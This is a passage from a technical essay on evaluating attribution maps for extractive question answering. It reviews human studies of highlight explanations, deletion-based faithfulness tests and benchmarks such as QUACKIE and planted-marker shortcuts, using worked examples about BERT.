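People also take an explanation to answer "why this rather than that?", usually without saying what "that" is. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which explains why Elmo drank something, but not why he chose water over tea. A map with a blank baseline has the same limitation because it compares "Stanford University" with a blank, not with San Jose State.

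### The intentions people add

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the wider gap to how people explain behaviour to each other. A human explanation gives a chain of causes, and the listener infers an intention behind it. People even ascribed emotions and intentions to animated shapes in a 1944 experiment that the paper cites. If a program keeps translating "doctor" with masculine forms, its users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no system of beliefs.

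Jacovi and Goldberg use "causal attribution" for the chain of causes and "social attribution" for the intention people add to it. A faithful explanation gets the causes right, but it is "aligned" only if the model also behaves as the explanation leads people to expect.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two behaviours that people may attribute to a model when they see highlighted text. Someone who reads the highlight as a summary believes the model first picked out the important words, with no answer in mind, and then decided from those words. Someone who reads it as evidence believes the model decided first and then pointed to words that support the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg developed this account for systems that select words and then predict from them. They discuss coloured maps only briefly, and suggest that people can read such a map as evidence or as a set of claims about which of two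 words mattered more.

In one fictional case, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short, and the system labels the review negative. The component that selects the highlight based that label on "Iran", and would have produced a different one for "Hawaii", but it passes on only "disappointed". The highlight is faithful by the usual definition. A reader would think the system had made an innocent mistake about one word, when it had learned a prejudice.

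An answer-only map is reasonable as evidence, because "Stanford University" does support the answer, and De Cao and colleagues found by exact search that BERT needed little more to produce it. Read as a summary, the map would mean that BERT decided without using "Broncos" or "practiced", which is false if BERT used either word.

Suppose one model connects "Broncos" with "practiced", and another picks the first place name after "Broncos". Both answer "Stanford University", and both maps may highlight little else. A reader checks the passage, agrees with the answer, and sees a highlight that appears to show the model's evidence. The correct answer is some reason to trust the model, but the highlight adds no further reason, because it would probably have fallen on "Santa Clara Marriott" if the model had wrongly given that answer.

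A model that only matched "where" with place names could produce a map in which all four places are bright. Readers may mistake this map for evidence that the model checked each place against the question, as a careful person would.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people decide when to believe a question-answering system. The system searched Wikipedia for passages and extracted a short answer from one of them. Each of 525 crowdworkers saw or heard 40 questions with the system's answers, half of which were wrong, and accepted or rejected each answer. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

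The explanations were pieces of text, not attribution maps. Each of the seven groups had 75 people, and the table gives the share of answers they judged correctly.

| What people received | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Answer, confidence and a written summary of the evidence | 71.3% | not tested |
| Answer, confidence and the sentence containing the answer | 75.6% | 74.7% |
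| Answer, confidence and the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The evidence sentence clearly helped when spoken, raising accuracy by 7.5 points over confidence alone. The on-screen results look similar, but González and colleagues had to compare them with spoken baselines. People still accepted 40% of wrong answers with confidence alone, 34% with a spoken sentence, and 30% with the passage on screen.

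About 60 to 65% of people's errors involved text that sounded right but didn't answer the question. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered "Saint Anthony of Padua" and quoted a sentence that calls him a Portuguese priest and friar. The sentence doesn't mention adoption, but many people accepted the answer. Another 30 to 35% of errors came from word overlap. Asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30, from a sentence that begins "A total of 30 teams play in the National League" and goes on to include the American League. The right number, 15, appears later in the sentence. Word overlap can evidently mislead people as well as models.

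González and colleagues removed correct answers with irrelevant evidence before the study, so it can't show whether people notice when an answer is right by luck. For example, they excluded cases like naming Oscar Nuñez as the actor who plays Oscar in "The Office" when the evidence was only that he is a Cuban-American actor and comedian. They also removed answers of the wrong type, so the remaining wrong answers were of the right type, like those a type-matching model would give.

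People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. Half of those who received only the answer called the responses helpful, though their accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among those who read whole passages and gave usable feedback, 40% asked for the important parts to be highlighted, but the study didn't test whether highlights would have improved their decisions. González and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber that did show highlights to trivia players, but alongside the model's confidence and influential training examples.

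These results support one good use of a highlighted answer, which is to help readers check it against the text. An extractive model takes its answer from a particular place in the text, so a highlight there directs the reader to the sentence "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University". The reader can then check the answer without knowing anything about BERT, and can read the word "practiced" even though the map left it pale. The predicted span and its sentence are enough for this check, so no attribution method is needed. The check is less reliable for models that generate their answers, since Basu and colleagues found attention pointing to the passage even when a model had answered from memory.

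### Measuring whether answer and explanation belong together

A system can also give a right answer with an explanation that has little to do with it. Schuff, Adel and Vu found this in HotpotQA systems that predict both an answer and its supporting sentences (*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, 2020). Some explanations left out sentences the model had used ("silent facts"), so the answer appeared nowhere in the explanation. Others included sentences unrelated to the answer ("unused facts").

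The usual F1 score doesn't detect this, because it compares the answer and the explanation with human labels, not with each other. It also gives no credit to an explanation that correctly shows where a wrong answer came from. Schuff and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that need no human labels.

The fact-removal score, FARM, uses the model's own division of the text into relevant and irrelevant sentences. Let c<sub>rel</sub>(k) be the share of answers that change after removing up to k relevant sentences, and c<sub>irr</sub>(k) the share that change after removing up to k irrelevant ones:

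$$\mathrm{FARM}(k)=\frac{c_{\mathrm{rel}}(k)}{1+c_{\mathrm{irr}}(k)}$$

The score is 1 if removing the relevant sentences always changes the answer and removing the others never does. The answer-location score, LocA, uses only the position of the answer. If I of the A answers lie inside the explanation and O lie outside it, then

$$\mathrm{LocA}=\frac{I}{A+O}$$

Schuff and colleagues compared an existing system with two modified versions. The first drops its representations of the sentences it did not select before it answers, but some information from those sentences may survive because earlier layers have already processed the whole text. The second is trained with a penalty for mismatches between its answer and its explanation. In the table, joint F1 combines the scores for answers and supporting sentences, and all values are percentages.

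| System | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 52.51 | 66.20 | 60.49 |
| Drops unselected sentences | 50.71 | 75.54 | 70.60 |
| Penalty for mismatches | 49.66 | 73.32 | 67.92 |

The existing system has the best F1 score and the worst coupling. In a user study, 40 people judged answers to 25 questions. Each person saw either one system's output or the human-labelled answers and explanations. Compared with the existing system, the two modified systems raised the share of correct judgements by 9.17% and 10.79%, and lowered the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 9.25% and 6.43%, respectively.

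FARM(4) and LocA ranked the three systems in exactly the reverse order of how often people accepted each system's wrong answers. Schuff and colleagues take this as a reason to choose models by these scores. The problem they describe is real, but their user study is weak evidence for these scores, because two unrelated rankings of three systems have a one in three chance of matching or being exactly reversed, and the study compared many pairs of rankings.

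The explanations were again whole sentences, which suit these scores because each sentence includes some context along with the answer. LocA would not work for single words, because a map that highlighted only the answer would get a perfect score on every question, even if it left out every other word the model had used. Leaving those words out would violate Schuff and colleagues' own requirement that an explanation contain all the information behind the prediction.

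### Can readers predict what the model will do?

If readers take highlights as claims about how changing the input would change the output, a direct test is to change the input and ask them what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this test with students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. In one version, the students saw a film review and the model's verdict, then predicted its verdict on an edited review. They did this first without explanations, then with them. In another version, they studied some examples and predicted the model's output on new ones. Right and wrong model outputs were equally common, so guessing the true label didn't help.

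Of the five explanation methods tested, LIME is the closest to an attribution map, though students saw its words with numerical weights. On film reviews, LIME raised their accuracy by 0.99 points, from an average of about 63%. The 95% confidence interval extends 9.58 points either way, so the effect could be useful or harmful. On tables of personal data used to predict income, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points.

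One item shows how the causal reading fails. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated the review as negative after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had given the three original words weights below 0.04, which suggests that changing them would have almost no effect. Across the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were right.

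The students rated LIME's explanations of the film reviews at 4.78 out of 7, the highest of the five methods. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. Researchers have since automated this kind of test for question answering.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, gave crowdworkers an easier task. BERT had classified a set of film reviews and news items. The workers saw only the words that an attribution method had ranked highest in each text and guessed the text's category. On the reviews, they scored 82.3% with words from integrated gradients, 42.9% with random words and 39.0% with words from LIME.

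This test measures whether the selected words suggest the right category to a person, not whether that person understands the model. It would be useless for extractive questions, because people could read the answer from a map that highlights only the answer.

### How people read the colours

The 2022 study by Schuff and colleagues examined how people read a coloured word. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short reviews with random colours and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to the model. Depth of colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other features of the words also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Word length also affected ratings in a German study with 25 people and in a third study, which had 60 participants and used real integrated-gradients scores.

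Participants' comments support the worry that readers think the model ignored pale words. Participants often judged a word against the darkest colours nearby. One gave "Best" a 2 because other words in "Best Electrician in Florence" were darker. Another wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name", which had little or no visible colour. On an answer-only map, the answer has the darkest shade, so readers would probably dismiss the cue in the same way.

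Participants also let their own opinions affect their ratings. One who saw a full stop coloured red gave it only a 3, unsure why it would matter. De Cao and colleagues found that BERT keeps punctuation for many layers, so people may discount such a highlight even when it is faithful.

Readers may instead overestimate the importance of names and numbers. In the German study, which presented the task as fact-checking, participants gave higher ratings to capitalised words, numbers and expressions of time such as "today" than to other words with the same depth of colour. German capitalises every noun, so the effect of capitals isn't specific to names. But *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) also reports effects of word length and capitalisation with English sentences from Wikipedia. A reader might therefore think "Stanford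 University" is even more important than its colour indicates.

Jacovi and colleagues also found that the colour of one word affects how important people rate its neighbour. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. With random scores, a dark word made an unrelated neighbour seem less important, but within a phrase such as "New York", a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important. With SHAP scores, the word on the right affected the one on the left instead, so the direction of the effect within phrases isn't settled. In "practiced at Stanford University", contrast with darker neighbours would probably make "at" seem less important.

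Some of these distortions come from the display and are fairly easy to fix. In the study by Schuff and colleagues, replacing coloured words with bar charts removed the effect of word length. But a bar chart would still show the cue at a quarter of the answer's height, and readers could draw the same wrong conclusion.

All of these colour studies concerned classification or fact-checking. They make it likely that people also misread maps for extractive question answering, but they don't measure how often this happens or how much a map that highlights only the answer changes people's trust.

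### What a reader may conclude

The table assumes that the attribution method is faithful to the model and that the caption gives the target and baseline.

| What stands out | A reader may conclude | A reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | The answer's words contributed to its score, as they almost always do | The model ignored the pale words, or had a good reason for its choice |
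| The answer and other names or numbers | These words affected the target and are worth testing with edits | The model checked each one against the question, or, without signs on the scores, that they supported the answer |
| The answer and a cue such as "practiced" | The cue affected the target in this passage | The model understood the cue as a person would, or would reject a similar phrase about the Panthers |
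| The predicted span, marked in its sentence with no attribution scores | This is the place in the text to check the answer | Anything about how the model chose it |

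## Deletion tests and the advantage they give to the answer span

Researchers usually check an attribution map by deleting words from the input. If the highlighted words mattered, the model's confidence in its prediction should drop without them and stay high with them alone. On extractive questions, a map that highlights only the answer scores very well on these tests, even if it leaves out the words that led the model to choose that answer over the other candidates.

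### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave the two tests their standard form in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. Let p(x) be the probability of the model's original prediction on the full input x, and let R be the set of highlighted words. Then x∖R is the input without those words, and x<sub>R</sub> is the input with only those words.

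$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus R)\qquad\qquad\mathrm{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(x_R)$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means deleting R hurts the prediction. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because this means R alone is nearly enough for the prediction. Sufficiency is negative if the model is more confident with R alone than with the whole text.

An attribution map scores every word, so the tests need a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also report the scores of random rankings for comparison.

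The tests can distinguish between attribution methods. In MultiRC, one of the benchmark's tasks, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.213, compared with 0.036 for attention weights and 0.029 for random scores. Attention weights agreed better with the human rationales, so anyone judging the two methods by that agreement alone would have chosen the one that did worse on deletion.

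DeYoung and colleagues define the tests for classification, and none of their seven datasets requires a model to select a span. Deleting the answer span removes the text the model is supposed to select, whereas a classifier can still choose a label such as "true" however many words are deleted.

### How an answer-only map wins both tests

In the constructed example, A scores 5 with the full passage, including 2 points from the cue, and its rival B scores 3. A softmax over the two gives A a probability of 0.88.

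Deleting the answer leaves A with a score of 0 and the other candidate with 3, so the probability of A falls to 0.05. Deleting the cue leaves both candidates with a score of 3, so the probability of A is 0.50. If only the answer remains, A leads by 3 to 0 and its probability is 0.95. If only the cue remains, both candidates score 0 and the probability of A is 0.50.

| What the map highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
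|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.83 | −0.07 |
| Cue only | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Answer and cue | 0.83 | −0.11 |

The answer-only map scores better than the cue-only map on both tests, although the cue is the only reason the model prefers A. Adding the cue to the answer-only map doesn't change its comprehensiveness and improves its sufficiency by only 0.04. Comprehensiveness also doesn't distinguish this model from one that ignores the cue and gives A itself 5 points, since the answer-only map scores 0.83 for both.

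Averaging over several cut-offs doesn't help much. In a 150-word passage, the top 5% is seven or eight words, enough to include most SQuAD answers. If a map ranks the answer first, the answer is deleted at the 5% cut-off and every higher one, and the order of the other words hardly affects the result.

The answer span's advantage depends on how its words are deleted. Cutting them out of the passage removes the original span, so its probability is zero by definition and comprehensiveness reaches its maximum for any model. If mask tokens replace the words, the model can still select that position, though the masked text provides little basis for doing so.

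Normalising the scores doesn't remove the advantage either. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) uses versions that compare each result with the model's output on an empty input. In the example, the empty input gives A a probability of 0.50. The answer-only map has a perfect normalised sufficiency of 1, and the cue-only map has 0. Normalised comprehensiveness is about 2.2 for the answer and 1 for the cue. The answer scores above 1 because deleting it alone lowers A's probability more than deleting everything, which would also remove the rival.

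Researchers use deletion tests on extractive questions. On SQuAD 2.0, Lan and colleagues delete the lowest-ranked words first, then the highest-ranked words first, and compare how much the model's output degrades. In experiments on longer extracted answers, such as summaries, Basu and colleagues treat a larger change in log-probability as a sign of faithful attribution. Both measures probably favour maps that highlight the text the model has to copy. Ramnath and colleagues' flip fraction can likewise be low simply because the procedure deletes the answer first.

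### What a good sufficiency score measures

Deleting everything but the answer removed both the cue and the rival. Losing the cue lowered A's own score from 5 to 3, and A's probability rose only because the rival was gone. The answer-only map's sufficiency of −0.07 therefore doesn't show that the answer is strong evidence by itself.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments on classification. They measured the sufficiency of human rationales on six datasets with four models, including BERT. They expected low scores to identify informative rationales, and therefore to go with correct predictions, but in several settings they found the opposite. They also trained the models to direct their attention to the rationales. For BERT, this training helped most in detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics. On that task,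 the trained model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of examples with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. For ModernBERT, on the task where it gained most, the difference was only 1 point.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the words outside the rationale, and they rename it "contextual impact". Their result may be partly due to calculating the score from the probability of the correct label. When a model is wrong, that probability is already low with the full text and can't fall much further, so wrong predictions tend to have low scores. Their interpretation still fits the constructed example, where the answer scores well because San Jose State is deleted.

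The score also depends on the model. With the same human rationales, BERT's average sufficiency was positive on every task, while ModernBERT's was negative overall. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) had already pointed out that using human rationales as a gold standard is contradictory, because they need not score well on either test. On an extractive question, a person who marked only "Broncos" and "practiced" would have given a good reason for the answer, but those words would probably score poorly.

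### Keeping the candidates in place

The most direct fix is to leave all the candidates in the passage and test only the ranking of the other words. In the example, deleting the cue then lowers the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.50, so the cue's comprehensiveness is 0.38. Keeping only the cue and the two candidates leaves the probability at 0.88, so its sufficiency is 0. A map that highlights only the answer ranks no other words, so it does worse on both tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.38.

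Earlier studies have also protected part of the input from deletion. Feng and colleagues deleted words only from the question, which left every candidate answer in the passage. On classification tasks that pair a query with a document, Hase and colleagues deleted words only from the document, because the query usually specifies how the model should process it.

But a test that never deletes certain words, such as the question, can't show whether the model uses them. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model kept its original prediction on 64.0% of examples, and on 68.4% of those it had answered correctly.

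Protecting the candidates has the same drawback. If a model always picks the second university in the passage, its answer depends on San Jose State being there, but the test never removes it. Someone also has to identify the candidates, as with a baseline that keeps them, and software that finds names would miss answers that are common noun phrases. The model's highest-scoring spans are a better guide to its candidates, though they often overlap. Some answers also contain their own cue, as in "because of their disastrous financial situation", where "because" helps to show that the phrase answers a "why" question.

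A simpler fix is to report each score with and without the answer, as Ramnath and colleagues did when they compared rationales with human annotations. This requires no list of candidates, since the model's prediction supplies the answer. In the example, it works for comprehensiveness, because deleting the cue while keeping A gives 0.38. Sufficiency is still nearly useless. If A always stays and B can be deleted, A has a probability of 0.95 with any irrelevant word and 0.99 with the cue. A proper test of sufficiency must also keep the rival candidates.

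Another option is to measure the gap between two candidates' scores instead of one probability. *EXCISE* (2026) does this on multiple-choice medical questions to find sentences that mislead the model. It blocks one sentence of the patient's story at a time and measures how far the lead of the top option over the runner-up shrinks:

$$a_i=m-\left(\ell^{(i)}_{o_1}-\ell^{(i)}_{o_2}\right)$$

Here m is the original lead, ℓ<sup>(i)</sup> are the scores with sentence i blocked, and o<sub>1</sub> and o<sub>2</sub> are the two options that originally scored highest.

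A gap is more informative than a probability when the model is very confident. If A scored 10 instead of 5, losing the cue's 2 points would lower A's probability by less than 0.01, but the gap would still shrink by 2. Measuring the gap doesn't remove the answer's advantage, however. In the original example, deleting the answer lowers the gap by 5, from 2 to −3, while deleting the cue lowers it by only 2. The method suits *EXCISE* because the options are separate from the patient's story, so blocking a sentence never removes an option. In an extractive passage, the candidates also need to be protected from deletion. A single gap also compares the answer with only one rival, and Stanford University has three.

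### Inputs unlike the training data

Hase and colleagues extend their objection about unfamiliar inputs to deletion tests. The deletion certainly causes any fall in confidence, but the size of the fall may depend on chance features of the model, because text with missing words is unlike the training data. They imagine a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To explain any prediction, the test replaces the word with a mask token, so every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, an input it never saw in training.

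Their experiments suggest that unfamiliar inputs affect comprehensiveness considerably. When they also trained BERT on shortened texts as a remedy, the comprehensiveness of the best rationales found by random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. However, the retrained model may also have learned to rely less on any particular words, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

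ROAR, a method from 2019, goes further by deleting the highest-ranked words from the training data and training a new model for each proportion of deleted words. This could go wrong on extractive questions. If blanks replaced the answer in every training passage, the new model could learn to select the blanks. It would still find the right position, so the answer's words would look unimportant. If the words were cut out instead, the model would have no answer to learn from.

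The answer would keep its advantage even if passages with text deleted were perfectly familiar to the model. SQuAD 2.0 includes many passages that don't contain the answer, so a model trained on it should lower the probability of every span when given one. This response gives an answer-only map high comprehensiveness. The constructed example has no unfamiliar inputs, because its scores follow from a formula.

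Replacing words with plausible alternatives partly solves both problems. If another place name replaces "Stanford University" in the example, A still has its 3 points for being a place and 2 from the cue, so the probability at that position doesn't change and the answer's comprehensiveness is 0. If "stayed" replaces "practiced", the probability falls to 0.50 and the cue's comprehensiveness is 0.38. A real BERT would probably behave similarly on SQuAD, where Yan and colleagues found that renaming entities lowered its accuracy by only a few points.

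This works only if the test tracks the answer's position rather than its text. The replacements can also hide the cue's effect, because a language model that fills the gap in "The Broncos ___ at Stanford University" might well put "practiced" back, especially if it can see the question.

The available evidence on plausible replacements comes from classification and looks discouraging. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words and took higher accuracy as a sign that the altered text was more familiar to the model. Replacing the words with mask tokens and blocking attention to them gave the highest accuracy. Averaging over plausible replacements often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. But a plausible replacement can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a film review, and accuracy should then fall even if the text is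 natural.

Zhao and Aletras instead remove words only partly. If a word has an attribution score a between 0 and 1, their version of comprehensiveness sets each number in its embedding to zero with probability a. Their version of sufficiency keeps each number with probability a. This method uses the whole ranking and deletes few words completely.

The tests were compared by how often each one scored a real attribution above a random one. On four classification tasks, partial removal raised this rate from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Both improvements are clear, but chance would give 0.5. The rates below 0.5 may partly reflect ties, which count as failures.

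An answer-only map gets the same test scores under partial removal as under ordinary deletion. If the answer has a score of 1 and every other word has 0, the answer disappears completely and everything else stays.

### The choice of test decides the winner

Ju and colleagues argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes a single word is identical to leave-one-out. Using a deletion test to judge another method therefore measures how similar the two methods are.

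They showed this with a BERT model that classified film reviews. They compared leave-one-out with Marg, which averages over plausible replacements for a word, and with HEDGE, which scores a group of words by blanking out the rest. The table gives the average change in the model's output under three versions of the test, where higher values are better.

| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words | Blank out unimportant words |
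|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each attribution method scores best on the version of the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods. How researchers remove words doesn't always matter this much. Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores whether they deleted or masked the context, but they were averaging scores for human rationales, not comparing methods with similar scores.

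Shanklin, Němeček and Biega draw a less drastic conclusion in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They consider comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, and prove that any one of these measures can rank two explanations in the opposite order to the other two. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Researchers can justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation.

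Infidelity treats the attribution scores φ as predictions. Suppose an alteration lowers each feature i by an amount d<sub>i</sub> and lowers the model's score by Δ. Infidelity is the average squared error of the predicted fall over many such alterations:

$$\mathrm{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i} d_i\,\phi_i-\Delta\Big)^2$$

Infidelity can distinguish maps that comprehensiveness can't. In the constructed example, deleting the answer lowers A's score by 5, deleting the cue lowers it by 2, and deleting the rival leaves it unchanged. Integrated gradients gives them 4, 1 and 0. If the test deletes one item at a time, the average squared error is 0.67. A map that gives all 5 points to the answer has an error of 1.33. Both maps rank the answer first, so they have the same comprehensiveness when only the top item is deleted, but the second has higher infidelity because it leaves out the cue.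 A map that gives 2 points to the cue and nothing to the answer has a much larger error than either, because A's score does depend on the answer's words.

So deleting the answer is a fair test of a map meant to explain the size of A's score, but a map meant to explain why the model chose Stanford over San Jose State needs a test that keeps both names. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that deletion scores remain the usual evidence of faithfulness for highlighted words, but that highlights with high scores can be poor indicators of which context a model used. The latter finding comes from a different kind of test, in which the researchers know beforehand which part of the text the model relied on.

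## Tests with a known right explanation

Researchers can know which words a model relies on if they design the task so that no other words lead to the right answer. They can then check whether an attribution map ranks those words highest, without deleting words or asking people which maps look convincing. De Cao and colleagues did this with their digit-counting task, but only for a small network that read lists of digits. With real text, it is harder to be sure the model uses the chosen words. The choice of words also determines whether a map that highlights only the answer passes the test.

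### The sentence that contains the answer

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, built a test of this kind from SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. They turned question answering into a yes/no task: does this passage contain the answer? The question Q stays fixed, so the passage C is the only input, and the output is "yes" (1) whenever the question-answering model f returns a span:

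$$g(C)=\mathbf{1}\{f(Q,C)\neq\emptyset\}$$

The right explanation for a correct "yes" is the sentence that contains the answer. This label comes from the dataset, so nobody has to judge what a good explanation is. Rychener and colleagues leave out all other predictions, because a passage without an answer has no such sentence and a wrong "no" would need a different explanation.

They considered using only the answer's words as the right explanation, but chose the whole sentence because it also includes the words that show why the answer is right. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the passage says "The capital of France is Paris", the words "capital of France is" show that the passage answers the question, which "Paris" alone doesn't show unless the model has already learned the fact.

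To check this choice, they removed the sentence from each passage, and the question-answering model's probability of "yes" fell by 0.70 on average. When they kept only that sentence, it fell by 0.04. A single sentence was therefore usually enough for the model, even though the passages averaged 5.32 sentences.

The answer sentence was not always necessary, though. Rychener and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa model trained directly on the yes/no task. Its predictions were so confident that removing the sentence changed the probability by either 0 or 1. The average fall was 0.62, so the model must have kept predicting "yes" for roughly 38% of the passages. Perhaps the other sentences contained another candidate answer or repeated words from the question. This weakens the paper's argument that a successful classifier must base its prediction on the answer sentence.

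Rychener and colleagues score an attribution map by giving each sentence the sum of its word scores, or the highest of them, and checking whether the top-scoring sentence is the right one. The table shows the percentage of SQuAD questions for which it was. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several slightly noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Question-answering model, summed | Question-answering model, highest word | Yes/no model, summed |
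|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91.1 | 80.8 | 74.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 91.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.9 | 87.1 | 66.7 |
| LIME, 100 samples | 69.9 | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 65.9 | 62.3 | 54.9 |
| Random scores | 25.4 | 25.4 | 24.6 |

Rychener and colleagues conclude that people should use gradients whenever they can access the model's internals. But the comparison is unfair to LIME. Its score rose from 38.5 with 10 altered copies of the passage to 69.9 with 100, and they didn't have the resources to run the default of 5,000.

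They also propose a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far the right sentence's score stands out from the others. It doesn't seem very useful, since integrated gradients got 37.32 and random scores got 37.34 with summed scores on the question-answering model. The formula squares the difference, so a right sentence that scores far below the others gets as high a ratio as one that scores far above them.

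### What an answer-only map scores on QUACKIE

In the Broncos passage, the right explanation is the whole sentence "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott." A map that highlights only "Stanford University" gets a perfect score, because those words are in that sentence. For the same reason, a map also gets a perfect score if it highlights only "stayed" or only the wrong answer, "Santa Clara Marriott". A map fails only if it assigns more attribution to the Panthers' sentence than to this one.

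QUACKIE can therefore detect a method that highlights the wrong part of the passage, but not one that leaves out the cue. This limitation is odd, given that QUACKIE uses whole sentences because "Paris" alone is not a sufficient reason.

The test can also mark a faithful map as wrong. If the places in the Panthers' sentence made the model more likely to predict that the passage contained an answer, a faithful map should highlight them, but QUACKIE would count this as an error. The passages that still got a "yes" without their answer sentence suggest that other sentences influence the prediction fairly often.

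Setting the scores of the answer's words to zero before adding up each sentence's scores would remove the advantage of answer-only maps. A map that highlighted only the answer would then do no better than chance, while one that also highlighted "Broncos" and "practiced" would still pass. This is only a partial fix, because a map that highlighted "stayed" would pass too.

The same limitation affects conclusions that other researchers draw from the benchmark. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) used QUACKIE to compare explanations that score whole sentences with ones that score words, and concluded that sentence-based ones better represent the model's reasoning. The benchmark can show that sentence-based explanations find the right sentence more often, but not whether they better identify what mattered within it.

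### Planting words that determine the label

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* takes a more controlled approach, which is to add the important words to the data. The researchers used film reviews and Wikipedia comments, which a model had to classify as positive or negative, or as toxic or not. They invented marker words that occur nowhere in the original text and enlarged each dataset by 20% with examples that contained them. In these examples, the markers determined the label by one of three rules:

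- **Single marker:** one marker means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Marker in context:** these markers determine the label only if a third marker is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both markers are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the rules that involve two markers, the researchers also inserted single markers into some of the original examples without changing their labels, so a model couldn't succeed by looking for just one marker.

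They then tested whether BERT had learned the rules, using new examples in which only the markers determined the label. BERT scored at least 99.7%, so it must have used the markers. A BERT model trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The first model's accuracy on the original test sets fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so it could still do the original task nearly as well.

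The table shows results for BERT on the longer film reviews, which are about 200 words long. The percentages are the share of markers that a method ranked at the top, which means first for a single marker and in the first two positions for a pair. The last column shows how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find both words under the marker-in-context rule.

| Method | Single marker | Marker in context | Ordered pair | Depth to find both markers in context |
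|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector norm | 99% | 87% | 96% | 2 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 99% | 77% | 71% | 97 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 99% | 62% | 61% | 110 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 59% | 35% | 50% | 213 |
| Gradient, averaged over the vector | 41% | 38% | 41% | 203 |

A method that always finds one marker of a pair and misses the other scores 50%. Integrated gradients with a mask baseline scored 62% on the marker-in-context rule, but the average depth was 110 words. It often ranked one marker at the top and the other far down, among words that had no bearing on the label. A map that highlights "Stanford University" and misses "practiced" would fail similarly. LIME and integrated gradients both score 99% on the single-marker test, so that test does not reveal this failure.

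The best method also depends on the model. With an LSTM, the gradient's norm found only about half the markers under the two-marker rules. Gradient times input did poorly with BERT but found the single marker every time with the LSTM.

These results seem to conflict with QUACKIE. Averaging the gradient over a word's vector did badly here. Rychener and colleagues describe summing it, which would rank words in the same order, and that was among their best methods. They don't say whether they took absolute values first. If they did, their method was the same as one of the norms that did well here.

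*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* recommends the gradient's norm for checking whether a simple combination of words determines BERT's output. That advice may not carry over to extractive question answering. The norm has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against an output. This matters little when the planted markers alone determine the label, but more when a passage contains candidate answers that the model rejected. The results also come from a single training run per model, and the markers were artificial words that BERT had never seen before this training.

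### Planting an actor's name

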